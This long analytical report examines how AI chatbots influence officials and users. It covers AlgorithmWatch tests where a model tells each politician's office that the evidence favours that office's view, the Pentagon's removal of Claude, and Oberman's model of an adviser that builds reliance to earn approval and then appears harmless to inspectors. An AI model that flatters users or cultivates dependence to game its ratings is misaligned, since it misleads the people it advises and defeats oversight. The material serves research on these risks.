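If the United States buys $10 billion of goods from a country and sells it $4 billion, the deficit is $6 billion, or 60 per cent of imports. The tariff is half of that, 30 per cent. A country too poor to buy many American goods gets a tariff close to 50 per cent, even if it sells very little to the United States.

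Several chatbots gave the same formula when people asked them how to solve trade deficits, along with warnings that it was extremely simplistic and carried many risks. AlgorithmWatch says the administration seems to have taken its tariffs from such an answer, but admits that this cannot be proved.

The match is weak evidence that officials took the formula from a chatbot. An official could have devised such a simple formula in a few minutes, and chatbots learn from human writing, which may have already contained the idea. The people who tested the chatbots after the announcement also knew which answer they were looking for. The officials' prompts, if there were any, could show whether the formula came from a chatbot. If it did, officials left out the chatbot's warnings, and the chatbot had less control over the policy than the story implies.

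### Changing the politician

AlgorithmWatch could not obtain officials' real prompts, so it wrote its own. Training material often advises officials to give a chatbot context, such as which minister they are briefing. AlgorithmWatch varied such details to see whether the answers changed.

In one test, a model had to answer two emails about AI regulation for an imaginary policy analyst before a hearing in the German parliament. One came from the office of Saskia Esken of the centre-left SPD, and the other from the office of Merz, who leads the centre-right CDU. Both offices wanted to be "evidence-based" and asked which position the evidence most strongly supported. In each reply, the model had to assess the evidence in a few sentences, choose between strong regulation and caution about it, and state its confidence.

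The model's reply to Esken's office was that the evidence favoured strong regulation, while its reply to Merz's office was that the evidence favoured caution. It gave both with "medium" confidence, though the evidence cannot favour both positions overall.

The emails expressed different opinions as well as naming different politicians. Esken's office wrote that it supported strong regulation and feared that large companies would entrench their power. Merz's office wrote that it worried about the cost of complying with the rules. AlgorithmWatch attributes the result to switching the politician, but the model may have responded to these opinions and not to the names. The analyst had also asked for replies that were "maximally helpful to this recipient", which a model could take as a request to agree with each recipient.

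The test therefore cannot show that a politician's name alone reverses the evidence, or how often such reversals happen. AlgorithmWatch found that similar changes had no such effect in other cases, and that the chatbot sometimes detected that it was being asked to support a particular view. The example is still realistic in that officials usually know what their minister thinks and may well put it in the prompt.

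### Changing the source

In another test, the model rated an argument that Switzerland should reconsider nuclear power because the climate is warming and France's nuclear-heavy grid has low emissions. The scale ran from 0 (completely invalid) to 1 (compelling). The model rated the argument 0.78 when the prompt attributed it to the KOF Swiss Economic Institute, a university research centre, but 0.58 when the prompt attributed the same words to the Swiss Energy Foundation, which has long opposed nuclear power. In its explanation, the model called a pro-nuclear position from the foundation "highly implausible".

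The model rated the argument lower because its authorship seemed doubtful. There were some grounds for suspicion, since the attribution was part of an experiment, but a false attribution does not weaken an argument about emissions.

Michele Loi, who wrote the AlgorithmWatch study with Oliver Marsh, describes the underlying research in more detail in *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026). The paper reports 26 runs on two older models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o. In a typical run, the model rated an argument without a source and then rated the same words under a series of different names, all in one conversation, so its earlier ratings could have influenced later ones. The source made no difference in eight runs. In another, the model raised its rating of an argument for looser German borrowing rules from 0.65 to 0.75 when the prompt attributed it to Christian Lindner, a politician known for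 opposing such changes. The model's explanation was that the argument must be strong if it had persuaded him.

Loi then ran a larger study, with a published plan and a separate request for each rating. It collected 2,976 ratings from six systems. One comparison used two opposing arguments about American AI policy, each attributed to CODEPINK, an anti-war group, and to the College Republicans. These are the average ratings from GPT-6 Sol:

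| Argument | CODEPINK | College Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| National security | 0.359 | 0.639 |
| Civil rights | 0.742 | 0.721 |

If the model had simply marked CODEPINK down, the group's name would have lowered both ratings by about the same amount. Loi measured how far the results departed from this pattern by subtracting one gap from the other:

(0.359 − 0.639) − (0.742 − 0.721) = −0.301.

A result of zero would have meant that the source affected both arguments equally. The national-security argument scored much lower under CODEPINK's name than under the College Republicans', while the civil-rights argument scored about the same under both. This may be because people would not expect the national-security argument from an anti-war group, an explanation that Loi's evidence supports. Three of the newer models, including GPT-6 Sol, showed effects that Loi counted as sizeable in both German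 and Swiss comparisons. GPT-4o and a specialised evaluation system showed no sizeable effects in any pair tested. The study removes the main weakness of the earlier runs and suggests that the problem affects some current models. It had no ratings without a source, so it cannot show whether one name lowered a rating or the other raised it.

Loi does not want models to ignore sources altogether. Someone who cannot check a claim has good reason to ask who is making it and what they stand to gain. An environmental group that admits an advantage of nuclear power may be more believable than a nuclear company making the same claim. By that reasoning, the Swiss Energy Foundation's name might have raised the rating. Loi objects that models combine separate questions in one number, including whether the source is credible, whether it really made the argument, and whether the argument is good. An official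 who sees only 0.58 cannot tell which of these lowered the rating.

### Why checking the facts is not enough

An official could check every sentence in the reply to Merz's office and find nothing false. Complying with regulation costs money, and large companies can usually afford it more easily than small ones. The reply to Esken's office could be equally accurate about the power of large companies. The two replies differ in how much weight they give each consideration, and an official can't look up the correct weights. Anyone who read both replies would easily see the problem, but an official briefing one minister would normally ask for only one.

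She would have the same difficulty with the nuclear argument. She could confirm that France's grid has low emissions and that the Swiss Energy Foundation opposes nuclear power, but would still have no reason to question the 0.58. She would discover the problem only by submitting the argument again under another name.

British guidance tells officials to "review and validate AI outputs". AlgorithmWatch objects that this assumes reviewers can tell what the AI contributed. The official who wrote the prompt may know, but her director probably sees only a finished briefing, and the minister may see a summary of that. By then, a phrase such as "the evidence suggests" could be based on a study, the official's judgement, or a detail in her prompt.

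Romer and Rosenthal's agenda-setter steers a decision because he wants a particular result. The model in AlgorithmWatch's test did not need to prefer either policy, and no company had to choose one for it, because the model presented the politician's opinion from the prompt as a finding about the evidence. If Merz's office had asked Claude or ChatGPT the same question, the office might have become more confident without learning anything.

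A chatbot that repeats its users' opinions is unusually hard to judge as an adviser. A user has little reason to check advice she already agrees with, even if her opinion is wrong and the policy would defeat her own aims. Aghion and Tirole's principal has similarly little reason to check a like-minded agent. Human advisers flatter ministers too, but an official who sent opposite conclusions to two politicians would risk her reputation if they compared notes, while a chatbot can send every office that consults it the conclusion that office already favours.

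Nobody directs this kind of influence, so it is not yet power, but it could give power to an official who understood it. She could write the prompt so that the model's answer supported the policy she preferred, then present that answer to her minister as an impartial review of the evidence. The company that trains the model could also change how readily it agrees with its users.

How much this matters depends on what officials ask. Marsh (2026) points out in *We Need Google Trends for AI* that a prompt with a harmful answer does little damage if nobody uses it, whereas a prompt that goes wrong one time in a hundred could be dangerous if millions of people use it. Even at Redbox's scale, a fault in 1 per cent of answers would have affected about 300 messages a week. But nobody can estimate the true fault rate from prompts invented by researchers, and governments have released hardly any real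 ones.

### Whether chatbots widen officials' choices

Chatbots may well show officials ideas and arguments they would otherwise miss. Wildberger asks for two or three further ideas each time, and his staff might not have raised some of them. A junior official with an afternoon to prepare a briefing can ask for the best arguments against her department's policy, even if she doesn't have time to find an expert who disagrees with it. In early March 2020, SAGE's modellers spent too little time on the option of a lockdown. An official with a modern chatbot could have asked for every measure other countries were considering, including those that seemed politically impossible.

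A chatbot could also weaken the civil service's control over what ministers see. A minister who suspects her officials have left out an option can use the chatbot to look for it, though she gains less if they used the same model to write their advice.

AlgorithmWatch accepts that teams could use chatbots to widen their range of ideas if they record their prompts and discuss the answers. Colleagues with different assumptions would then ask different questions and notice when the answers conflicted. Officials who work alone and phrase their questions in similar ways might get similar answers and mistake them for a consensus. AlgorithmWatch's tests did not measure the range of options that officials see, so the tests cannot show which effect is larger.

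A chatbot's influence on officials probably depends a lot on whether they ask it more than once. Both the German government's guidelines and a guide from Cambridge's Bennett Institute recommend trying several prompts for the same task. For a few days in the autumn of 2026, the British government instead recommended that civil servants use AI only when necessary, choose smaller models, and send as few prompts as possible, to save energy and money.

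Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, ordered a change to the guidance because it did not reflect the government's ambition to increase the use of AI. Koopman (2026) reported on 1 October in *AI minister updates guidance after 'don’t thank ChatGPT' advice to civil servants* that the new version puts more emphasis on responsible use. Civil servants must check answers for inaccuracies, bias and unfairness, and remain responsible for any decision they make with AI. An official who follows these instructions carefully could still miss both of the effects in AlgorithmWatch's tests unless she also asks the question differently.

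### Reliance on American companies

The models behind Redbox came from American companies, as do the products departments have adopted since. In July 2026 a House of Commons committee warned that the UK "may not be able to count on its allies" for technologies important to its economy and security. According to eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence*, the committee cited American restrictions on Anthropic's latest models and later limits on access to OpenAI's.

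British departments could close Redbox easily because other companies offered similar tools. They would have much less choice if the US government restricted several of those companies at once. Switzerland has somewhat more protection because GovGPT uses a version of Meta's Llama that a government can run on its own computers. Avoiding reliance on American companies is also an aim of Germany's federal guidelines on AI. A government that runs its own copy of a model can continue using it if the supplier changes its terms, but the model will still have whatever assumptions the supplier trained into it.

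## The US military's removal of Claude

British departments could close Redbox because similar chatbots were already on sale. The US military faced a harder task in February 2026, when President Trump ordered it to stop using Claude, until then the only large language model publicly known to run on the Pentagon's classified networks. The order came just before a war with Iran, in which the military used Claude. The following months tested whether an institution can give up an AI adviser it relies on.

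### The dispute and the order

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. It reached their classified networks through Amazon Web Services and the data-analysis company Palantir, according to *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision…* (Vincent, 2026). In July 2025 Claude's maker, Anthropic, won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to bring AI into more of the Pentagon's work.

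Lauren Kahn, a researcher and former Pentagon official, says in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that the military used Claude more like a chatbot than an agent. It summarised large amounts of information and had no connection to weapons, so in that role it was advisory AI. Pentagon staff also wrote software with Claude Code, a programming tool, and built agents to sift data, so removing Claude would take away more than advice.

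The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts of the disagreement. Anthropic's terms had always barred the Pentagon from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept these two.

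The Pentagon held that the military should decide how to use a lawful tool, and that no supplier should "insert itself into the chain of command" (quoted in O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*). Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, said that federal law and Pentagon policy already ruled out the two uses that worried Anthropic, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic replied that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible. It accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and said its limits covered broad areas of use, not particular operations.

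On 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products and gave the military six months to phase them out. Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products "as soon as practical" and within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). That made the deadline 2 September.

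Hegseth had issued designations under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend one designation while it considered the case, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), so the military had to keep removing Claude in the meantime. In August a judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, struck down the other designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views. On 25 September the Washington court upheld the first by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority took seriously Hegseth's fear that an overly restricted model might shut down during an operation. In November, Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that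 the full appeals court would probably rehear the case.

The dispute was about how much control a supplier should have over the use of its product, and had little to do with the quality of Claude's advice. Lin found that Anthropic's restrictions existed only in the contract, and that the company could not enforce them technically or see directly how the Pentagon used Claude. Anthropic's bargaining power came mostly from the Pentagon wanting to keep Claude.

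Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, none of which would ever hold "veto power" over it. At the same meeting, he warned that he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin took this threat as a sign that Hegseth did not really think the company was dangerous. It also suggests that Hegseth expected losing Claude to hurt the Pentagon, although he may have been bluffing.

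### Why removal was slow

Officials and contractors told Reuters in March that some users were stalling on orders to stop using Claude because they thought it was better than the alternatives. Several spoke anonymously, and their accounts are not enough to establish how common this was.

Any replacement needed security approval before it could run on a classified network. Anthropic had gone through 18 months of vetting before it was cleared to support top-secret work. A second company, Elon Musk's xAI, received approval for classified settings only in the week of Trump's order. OpenAI announced a classified deal hours after the order, but its models still had to be installed. Kahn said that even putting Microsoft Office on Pentagon computers "takes months and months and months". In mid-March the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, expected to need more than a month just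 to start moving off the Anthropic products in use in Iran operations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

Palantir's Maven Smart System, which the military uses for intelligence analysis and targeting, also depended on Claude. It contained prompts and automated sequences of tasks that people had built with Claude Code. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping models was simple, but one of Reuters' sources said that Palantir would also have to rebuild parts of the software. Developers elsewhere in the Pentagon expected to lose the agents they had made.

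After months of use, staff also knew which prompts worked badly with Claude and which of its answers needed a second look. Kahn worried that they would keep looking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made different ones. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, a user who knows an adviser's weaknesses can check its advice with less effort, so changing advisers makes checking harder for a while. The most skilled users had the most to lose because they had the most elaborate workarounds for Claude.

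Some of the delay was a bet on a settlement. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to "slow-roll" the removal, expecting the government and Anthropic to settle before the deadline. A manager who thinks Claude will be back in a few months has good reason to wait, even if replacing it would be easy. Outsiders who saw only the delay could wrongly conclude that the agency depended on Claude.

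The defence manufacturer Lockheed Martin expected "minimal impacts" from the order because it did not rely on a single supplier of language models for any part of its work. Lockheed had reason to reassure its largest customer, but its explanation is plausible.

### How long it took

Joe Saunders, who runs a government contractor, told Reuters in March that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. On 10 September, Michael told reporters that about 90 per cent of the work on classified systems had already moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He added that all the Maven work had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

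On 5 October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. According to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean summary of the BBC's report, the original target was the end of August, but the removal was delayed because Claude was in several systems. Outsiders cannot inspect a classified network to check that none of the products remain.

If the BBC's report is accurate, the removal took a little over seven months from Trump's order. That was about a month longer than the Pentagon had allowed, but much faster than Saunders had forecast. He may have been thinking of replacing whole systems, while changing the model inside an approved platform might need less review. The Pentagon may also have rushed its reviews, which could lead to security problems later.

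Pressure from the top probably helped. One official said that staff were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this". City officials in DellaVigna and colleagues' study thought that making a change a priority for senior decision-makers would do the most to get it adopted, and the president's public order made this change a very high priority. An institution that had doubts about its AI adviser, but no public quarrel with its developer or deadline for removing it, might have found the adviser much harder to remove.

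### Dependence on Claude and dependence on AI

A hypothetical unit of analysts can complete 100 reports a week with Claude, 95 with a rival model once they are used to it, and 40 without AI. The unit would lose 5 reports a week by switching to the rival, plus any lost during the change, but 60 a week by giving up AI altogether. It depends heavily on AI and very little on its supplier, and a change of supplier reveals only how much it depends on the supplier.

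The Pentagon ended its dependence on Anthropic but did not reduce its dependence on AI advice, because it replaced Claude with other models. Maven's users received ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. On 31 August the Pentagon added both to GenAI.mil, its portal for unclassified work, which already offered Google's Gemini. The department had planned the portal for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026).

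Michael said that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, because any company's model might fall behind. He also said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than either. As the official responsible for the dispute, he had reason to describe the change favourably. In March an IT contractor had complained that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question.

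Having several suppliers makes the Pentagon's threat to leave any one of them more credible, but only if the others offer different terms. OpenAI accepted lawful use in its deal to replace Anthropic, but later amended the deal to add protections against domestic surveillance. In Romer and Rosenthal's model, a second adviser helps the minister only if the two advisers want different things. Similarly, a second supplier doesn't help the Pentagon if its staff and customers object to the same uses as the first supplier's.

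Some offices were starting to require AI. One official said in September that staff could not submit work until they had run it through AI at least once, partly to make them learn how to use it. This is institutional embedding on a small scale, and it works equally well with any company's model. Another official, who paid for Claude at home, claimed to do in 20 minutes with it what took four hours on government systems. The official attributed the difference to features that GenAI.mil lacked, such as the ability to build agents, and wanted the Pentagon's AI to do more.

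There is a little evidence that people could work without AI when they had to. After the order, some staff went back to using Microsoft Excel to search large datasets that Claude had searched for them. An official called the change wasteful, which suggests that the work still got done. But these staff were working this way only until another model arrived, and nobody asked a whole command to work without AI for a year.

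Having several models may even make it harder for staff to keep the skills they need to work without AI. If one model fails or its supplier withdraws it, staff can switch to another the same day, so they seldom have to practise working without one. An exit plan that names a second supplier would have spared the Pentagon much of its trouble in 2026, but it would not preserve those skills.

### Whether people lose the skill

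Researchers can measure such a loss more easily in medicine, where doctors perform the same task thousands of times. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the screen, and the doctor decides what to do about them.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopies at the end of 2021. After that, the date of the examination determined whether the doctor had AI assistance, so the same doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The study compared the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma in the three months before the tool arrived with the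 share in the three months after.

| Period and method | Colonoscopies | Patients with an adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| After, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

When doctors worked without AI, their detection rate fell by 6 percentage points, or about a fifth. The 95 per cent confidence interval was 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall. It remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. If the patients were otherwise similar, then in about six of every hundred, doctors found no adenomas where they would earlier have found at least one.

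However, the study compared two periods, and other things besides the arrival of AI may have changed between them. The centres performed 795 colonoscopies in the first three months and 1,382 in the next three, an increase of 74 per cent. Busier doctors may have been more tired or hurried. The study had no comparison group of doctors who worked through the same months without ever using AI. Such a group could have shown how much of the fall came from these other changes.

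The detection rate with AI is also puzzling. Randomised trials have generally found that AI helps doctors detect more adenomas, yet these doctors found fewer with it than they had alone a few months earlier. Something else, such as the workload or the mix of patients, may have lowered detection on all the later examinations. Or the doctors may have become less careful in general. That could lower detection even with AI, because AI can mark only what the camera shows, and the doctor still has to steer the camera and expose the whole surface of the bowel.

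Three months also seems a short time for such experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have got used to waiting for the tool to mark something, and paid less attention without it. If so, their detection rate might recover quickly once the tool was gone for good, but the study did not follow them long enough to find out. It gives good reason to look for skill loss elsewhere, but does not establish that AI caused this fall or that the fall will last.

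Intelligence analysts do a different job, and their skills may fade more slowly or not at all. If they do fade, giving up AI will reduce the analysts' output by more than it would now, while the loss from changing supplier will stay the same. If the analysts in the invented example lost a fifth of their unaided output, they would complete 32 reports a week without AI instead of 40. Giving up AI would then mean 68 fewer reports a week, while switching from Claude to a rival would still mean only 5 fewer.

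The Polish centres could measure their doctors' unaided work because the doctors went without the tool on some days of the trial. The Pentagon had a similar opportunity when some of its staff went back to Excel. If anyone compared that work with what the staff had produced using Claude, the results are not public.

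## Two mathematical models of advice and control

Kentucky's judges followed their risk scores less over the years, while some Pentagon staff stalled when told to stop using Claude. Two mathematical models from 2026 describe conditions under which advisers gain control. Adam Oberman of McGill University models one person who repeatedly consults an oracle AI. The research organisation RAND models groups that make decisions together.

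### How reliance grows

The main quantity in Oberman's model is reliance, written *ε* (epsilon), the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. A driver with an *ε* of 0.2 takes the recommended route on one trip in five. At 0 the adviser has no effect on her route, and at 1 it determines every route she takes.

In each round, the adviser sends a message and the person acts. Reliance then changes:

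*ε′* = (1 − *δ*)*ε* + *η*(1 − *ε*).

Here *ε′* is reliance in the next round, *δ* (delta) is the share of existing reliance that fades each round, and *η* (eta) is how strongly the message builds reliance. A flattering or habit-forming message has a high *η*, and a plain answer has an *η* of 0. The equation multiplies *η* by 1 − *ε* because a message can add reliance only where behaviour does not yet follow the advice. With no fading, a message with an *η* of 0.01 raises reliance from 0 to 0.01, but from 0.5 only to 0.505.

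If every message builds reliance at the same rate *η*, and reliance fades at rate *δ*, it settles at *η*/(*η* + *δ*). This level is one half when the two rates are equal. If reliance never fades, it approaches 1.

### When building reliance pays

In this model, the adviser's reward is the user's approval of each message, for example a rating. A plain answer is as helpful as possible. A message that builds reliance is slightly less helpful, so its content receives *c* less approval. Every message also receives a bonus of *αε*, because a user who already defers to the adviser questions it less and rates the same answer more highly. By building reliance, the adviser gives up *c* now in return for a larger bonus in later rounds.

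Whether this benefits the adviser depends on *γ* (gamma), a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of future approval in the adviser's objective. At a *γ* of 0.95, a point of approval in the next round is worth 0.95 of a point now, and a point ten rounds away is worth about 0.6. Oberman associates a high *γ* with assistants that have long memories and long relationships with their users.

Suppose reliance starts at zero. One message that builds reliance adds *η* to it, and so adds *αη* to approval in the next round. The extra approval then shrinks by a factor of *γ*(1 − *δ*) each round, because reliance fades and because later rounds count for less. Over all later rounds it comes to *γαη*/(1 − *γ*(1 − *δ*)). This exceeds the cost, *c*, only if *γ* is above a patience threshold:

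*γ*∗ = *c* / (*αη* + *c*(1 − *δ*)).

Oberman gives an example with these values:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *α* | Extra approval for each unit of reliance | 1 |
| *c* | Approval lost by sending a message that builds reliance | 0.1 |
| *η* | How strongly that message builds reliance | 0.01 |
| *δ* | Share of reliance that fades each round | 0 |

The threshold for *γ* is 0.1/0.11, or about 0.909. A message loses the adviser 0.1 when it is sent and raises approval by 0.01 in every later round, so the adviser breaks even if the later rounds together count as ten rounds at full value. At a *γ* of 0.9 they count as nine, and the adviser gives plain answers in every round. At 0.95 they count as nineteen, so the first message gains 0.19 in later rounds, which exceeds the loss of 0.1.

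Each further message gains less, because less behaviour remains to win over. If reliance does not fade, the adviser stops building it once *ε* reaches

1 − *c*(1 − *γ*)/(*αηγ*),

which is about 0.47 at a *γ* of 0.95. Getting there takes 64 rounds, after which the adviser gives plain answers for good. At a *γ* of 0.99, it would continue until reliance was about 0.9. Oberman compares this to a firm that first sells cheaply to win customers and later profits from those who would find it costly to leave. An inspector who arrived in round 65 would see only plain, helpful answers.

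The formula also implies that fading can remove the incentive altogether. If *cδ* is at least as large as *αη*, the threshold is 1 or more, so *γ*, which is always below 1, can never reach it. In the example, a fall in reliance of 10 per cent a round would be enough.

### What the person loses

In Oberman's example, the person chooses in each round between a hard task, which is worth 1 to her, and an easy one, which is worth nothing to her. On her own, she always does the hard task. The adviser's working messages recommend the easy one. Once reliance reaches 0.47, she does the hard task only about half the time, although her goals have not changed.

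Oberman measures the person's power by what she can guarantee herself regardless of what the adviser recommends, which here is 1 − *ε* per round. By this measure, she loses just as much power to an adviser that always recommends the hard task. She would get everything she wanted, but would have no protection if its recommendations changed. A high *ε* therefore means that a person is exposed to harm, not that the advice has harmed her.

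### Why a check at launch bounds nothing

A developer might try to make such a system safe by testing, before release, how much its messages can change what people do. Oberman considers a rule that no message may shift behaviour by more than the current level of reliance, *ε*. Every possible message satisfies this rule, because *ε* is defined as the share of behaviour that a message can redirect.

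The developer could also certify that reliance is low at launch. In the example, it could truthfully certify that reliance is zero, yet reliance would reach 0.47 after 64 rounds. Checking each message for bad recommendations would not solve the problem either, since a message can build reliance while recommending what the person was going to do anyway. For example, a navigation assistant could praise the route a driver had already chosen.

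Oberman proves that the launch figure alone cannot set a limit on the eventual loss, because reliance can get arbitrarily close to 1 if *γ* is high enough. He does not claim that the loss will be large in every deployment. Within the model, a developer who also knew *γ* and the other values could calculate where reliance would stop. A test before launch would therefore need to cover how long people will use the system and what its training rewards.

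### Caps and resets

A cap is a limit on reliance that nothing in the conversation can change. For example, an office might keep *ε* at or below 0.2 by having its staff decide four-fifths of their cases, chosen at random, without seeing any advice. In the example with two tasks, a person under this cap could be sure that she would do the task she values in at least 80 per cent of cases.

The guarantee is much weaker when one decision affects later ones, because one bad decision can spoil every round that follows. Oberman's general limit on the total loss is the cap divided by (1 − *γ*)². If *γ* is 0.95 and the cap is 0.2, the limit is 80. But the most the person could ever have had is 20, which is the total from 1 per round with later rounds counting for less. At this *γ*, the cap must be below 0.05 for the limit to rule out any possible loss. An adviser under a cap also still has an incentive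 to build reliance as far as the cap allows.

A reset, which Oberman describes as wiping memory, returns reliance to its starting level after a fixed number of rounds. It works by leaving too little time for later gains to make up for the adviser's initial loss. In a session of 15 rounds, the first message can raise approval in only the 14 later rounds. The total gain is 0.097, less than the 0.1 the adviser loses by sending the message, so it never starts building reliance. With 16 rounds, the gain rises to 0.102 and the adviser sends the message.

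The change at 16 rounds is small. By the same calculation, only the first message of a 16-round session is worth sending, and it raises reliance to 0.01. In 50-round sessions, the first 27 messages would be worth sending, and reliance would reach about 0.24 before each reset. A developer who set the limit slightly too high would therefore lose only a little of the protection.

A reset does not limit how much reliance can grow within a session. If messages built reliance much faster, with an *η* of 0.2, it could go from zero to about 0.96 in 15 rounds. A person who already trusts the adviser at the start of each session is exposed from the first message.

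Neither safeguard undoes what the adviser has already caused. Suppose an adviser urges a woman every week to sell her house, and a cap holds her reliance to 0.01. The chance that she still owns the house after 100 weeks is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent. Once she has sold it, a lower cap or a reset will not get it back. They also would not restore a skill that someone had lost through disuse, as the Polish doctors may have. A cap also blocks good advice along with bad, and a reset discards memory that may have been useful.

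### Whether building reliance costs approval

The results depend heavily on *c*, the approval an adviser gives up to build reliance. If *c* is zero, the patience threshold is also zero, and any adviser whose reward counts future approval at all will build reliance. The reset also fails to prevent this in any session of two rounds or more, because building reliance still increases the adviser's reward.

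Experiments on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with and flatter their users, suggest that *c* may be very small or even negative. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants who talked to a sycophantic model rated its responses more highly, trusted it more and were more likely to say they would return than those who talked to a less flattering one. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people tried three unlabelled chatbots, one that agreed with them, one that stayed neutral and one that challenged them. The one that agreed was the one 54.6 per cent most wanted to continue with, and those who chose it were more likely to say that their chatbot understood them best and was the easiest to talk to.

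If people like the messages that make them rely on a chatbot, a developer can produce reliance without any long-term plan. A system that learned only to please users in the current conversation would flatter them, and reliance would grow as a side effect. Patience matters in Oberman's model only because he assumes that building reliance requires a short-term sacrifice.

The training of current chatbots seems closer to this short-term case. Developers often train a preference model to predict which replies people will like, then use its scores to train the chatbot. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (*Who's in Charge?*, 2026) note that most of the data used to train such models captures short-term preferences. They tested one of Anthropic's preference models on 360 invented conversations that gave a chatbot an opening to take over the user's judgement, for example by telling her what to do. They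 generated 32 replies to each and picked the ones the preference model scored highest. Picking more selectively hardly changed the share of chosen replies that took over the user's judgement. This preference model therefore gave a chatbot little incentive either to build reliance or to avoid it. A chatbot rewarded for bringing users back month after month would be much closer to Oberman's patient adviser.

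### Whether reliance grows with use

Oberman calls his equation a caricature, and evidence from people who use AI repeatedly fits it only partly. In Ibrahim and colleagues' longest study, 1,364 people either talked to one of three kinds of chatbot every other day for three weeks or used none. People with the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood as the weeks passed, and people with the neutral one did too, to a lesser extent. No other measure from the sessions rose. The sycophantic chatbot's users reported stronger intentions to act on the advice they received than other chatbot users did, but those intentions did not strengthen over time. If intentions are a fair guide to behaviour, these people's reliance did not grow as the equation describes, though three weeks may be too short to tell.

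The same study casts doubt on resets, because people felt increasingly understood even though the chatbots kept no memory of earlier conversations. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, found something similar. On five consecutive days, 992 participants talked to a chatbot about relationships. Some chatbots remembered earlier sessions, some had answers from a survey about the participant, and some had neither. How competent and useful people found the chatbot, and how close they felt to it, changed mainly because they kept using it, whichever version they had. In Oberman's model, reliance is a property of the person, so deleting the chatbot's memory may leave the reliance unchanged. An effective reset might have to include time away from the chatbot.

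*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) cites earlier research which found that expert users gradually come to rely less on AI decision support. In the paper's experiment, people made personal finance decisions with an AI that withheld its advice at random. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable became more willing to accept the advice they did get, while those who did not tended to become less willing. If an office withheld advice in some cases, as with the cap in the example above, its most confident staff might therefore follow the remaining advice more closely.

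A single number for reliance also combines two decisions, whether to ask for advice and whether to follow it. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), people planned events and could ask an AI for help. They asked more often if they thought they were poor planners or that the AI would be useful, but neither belief predicted how much they relied on the advice they received. Reliance was associated with how often they used such tools in daily life. Two people with the same *ε* could therefore need different safeguards if one seldom asks but always follows the advice, while the other asks constantly but often rejects it.

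### People who think about the advice

The person in Oberman's model either does what the adviser recommends or does what she would have done anyway. Real people can also learn from advice without following it. A driver told to turn left might guess there is traffic ahead and choose a third route. Oberman shows that a person who can use advice this way can guarantee herself at least as much as one who cannot, so his limits overstate her possible loss. He leaves open whether her loss grows steadily as *ε* rises.

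That result assumes that she makes the best possible use of the messages. Someone who reasons badly from a misleading briefing may end up worse off than if she had never read it. Every fact she relies on may also come from the adviser even if she follows none of its recommendations, and *ε* would then show no influence. The model therefore misses much of the agenda-setting through which a chatbot's summary can affect a minister's choice. It also leaves out changes in what a person wants.

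Experiments suggest that many people come fairly close to either obeying an AI's advice or ignoring it. Shaw and Nave, in *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call the habit of adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny "cognitive surrender". They gave people reasoning problems and the option of consulting a chatbot, and secretly varied whether its answers were right. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that in the first study people opened the chatbot in more than half of the trials. When they did, they followed correct advice over 90 per cent of the time and incorrect advice about 80 per cent of the time.

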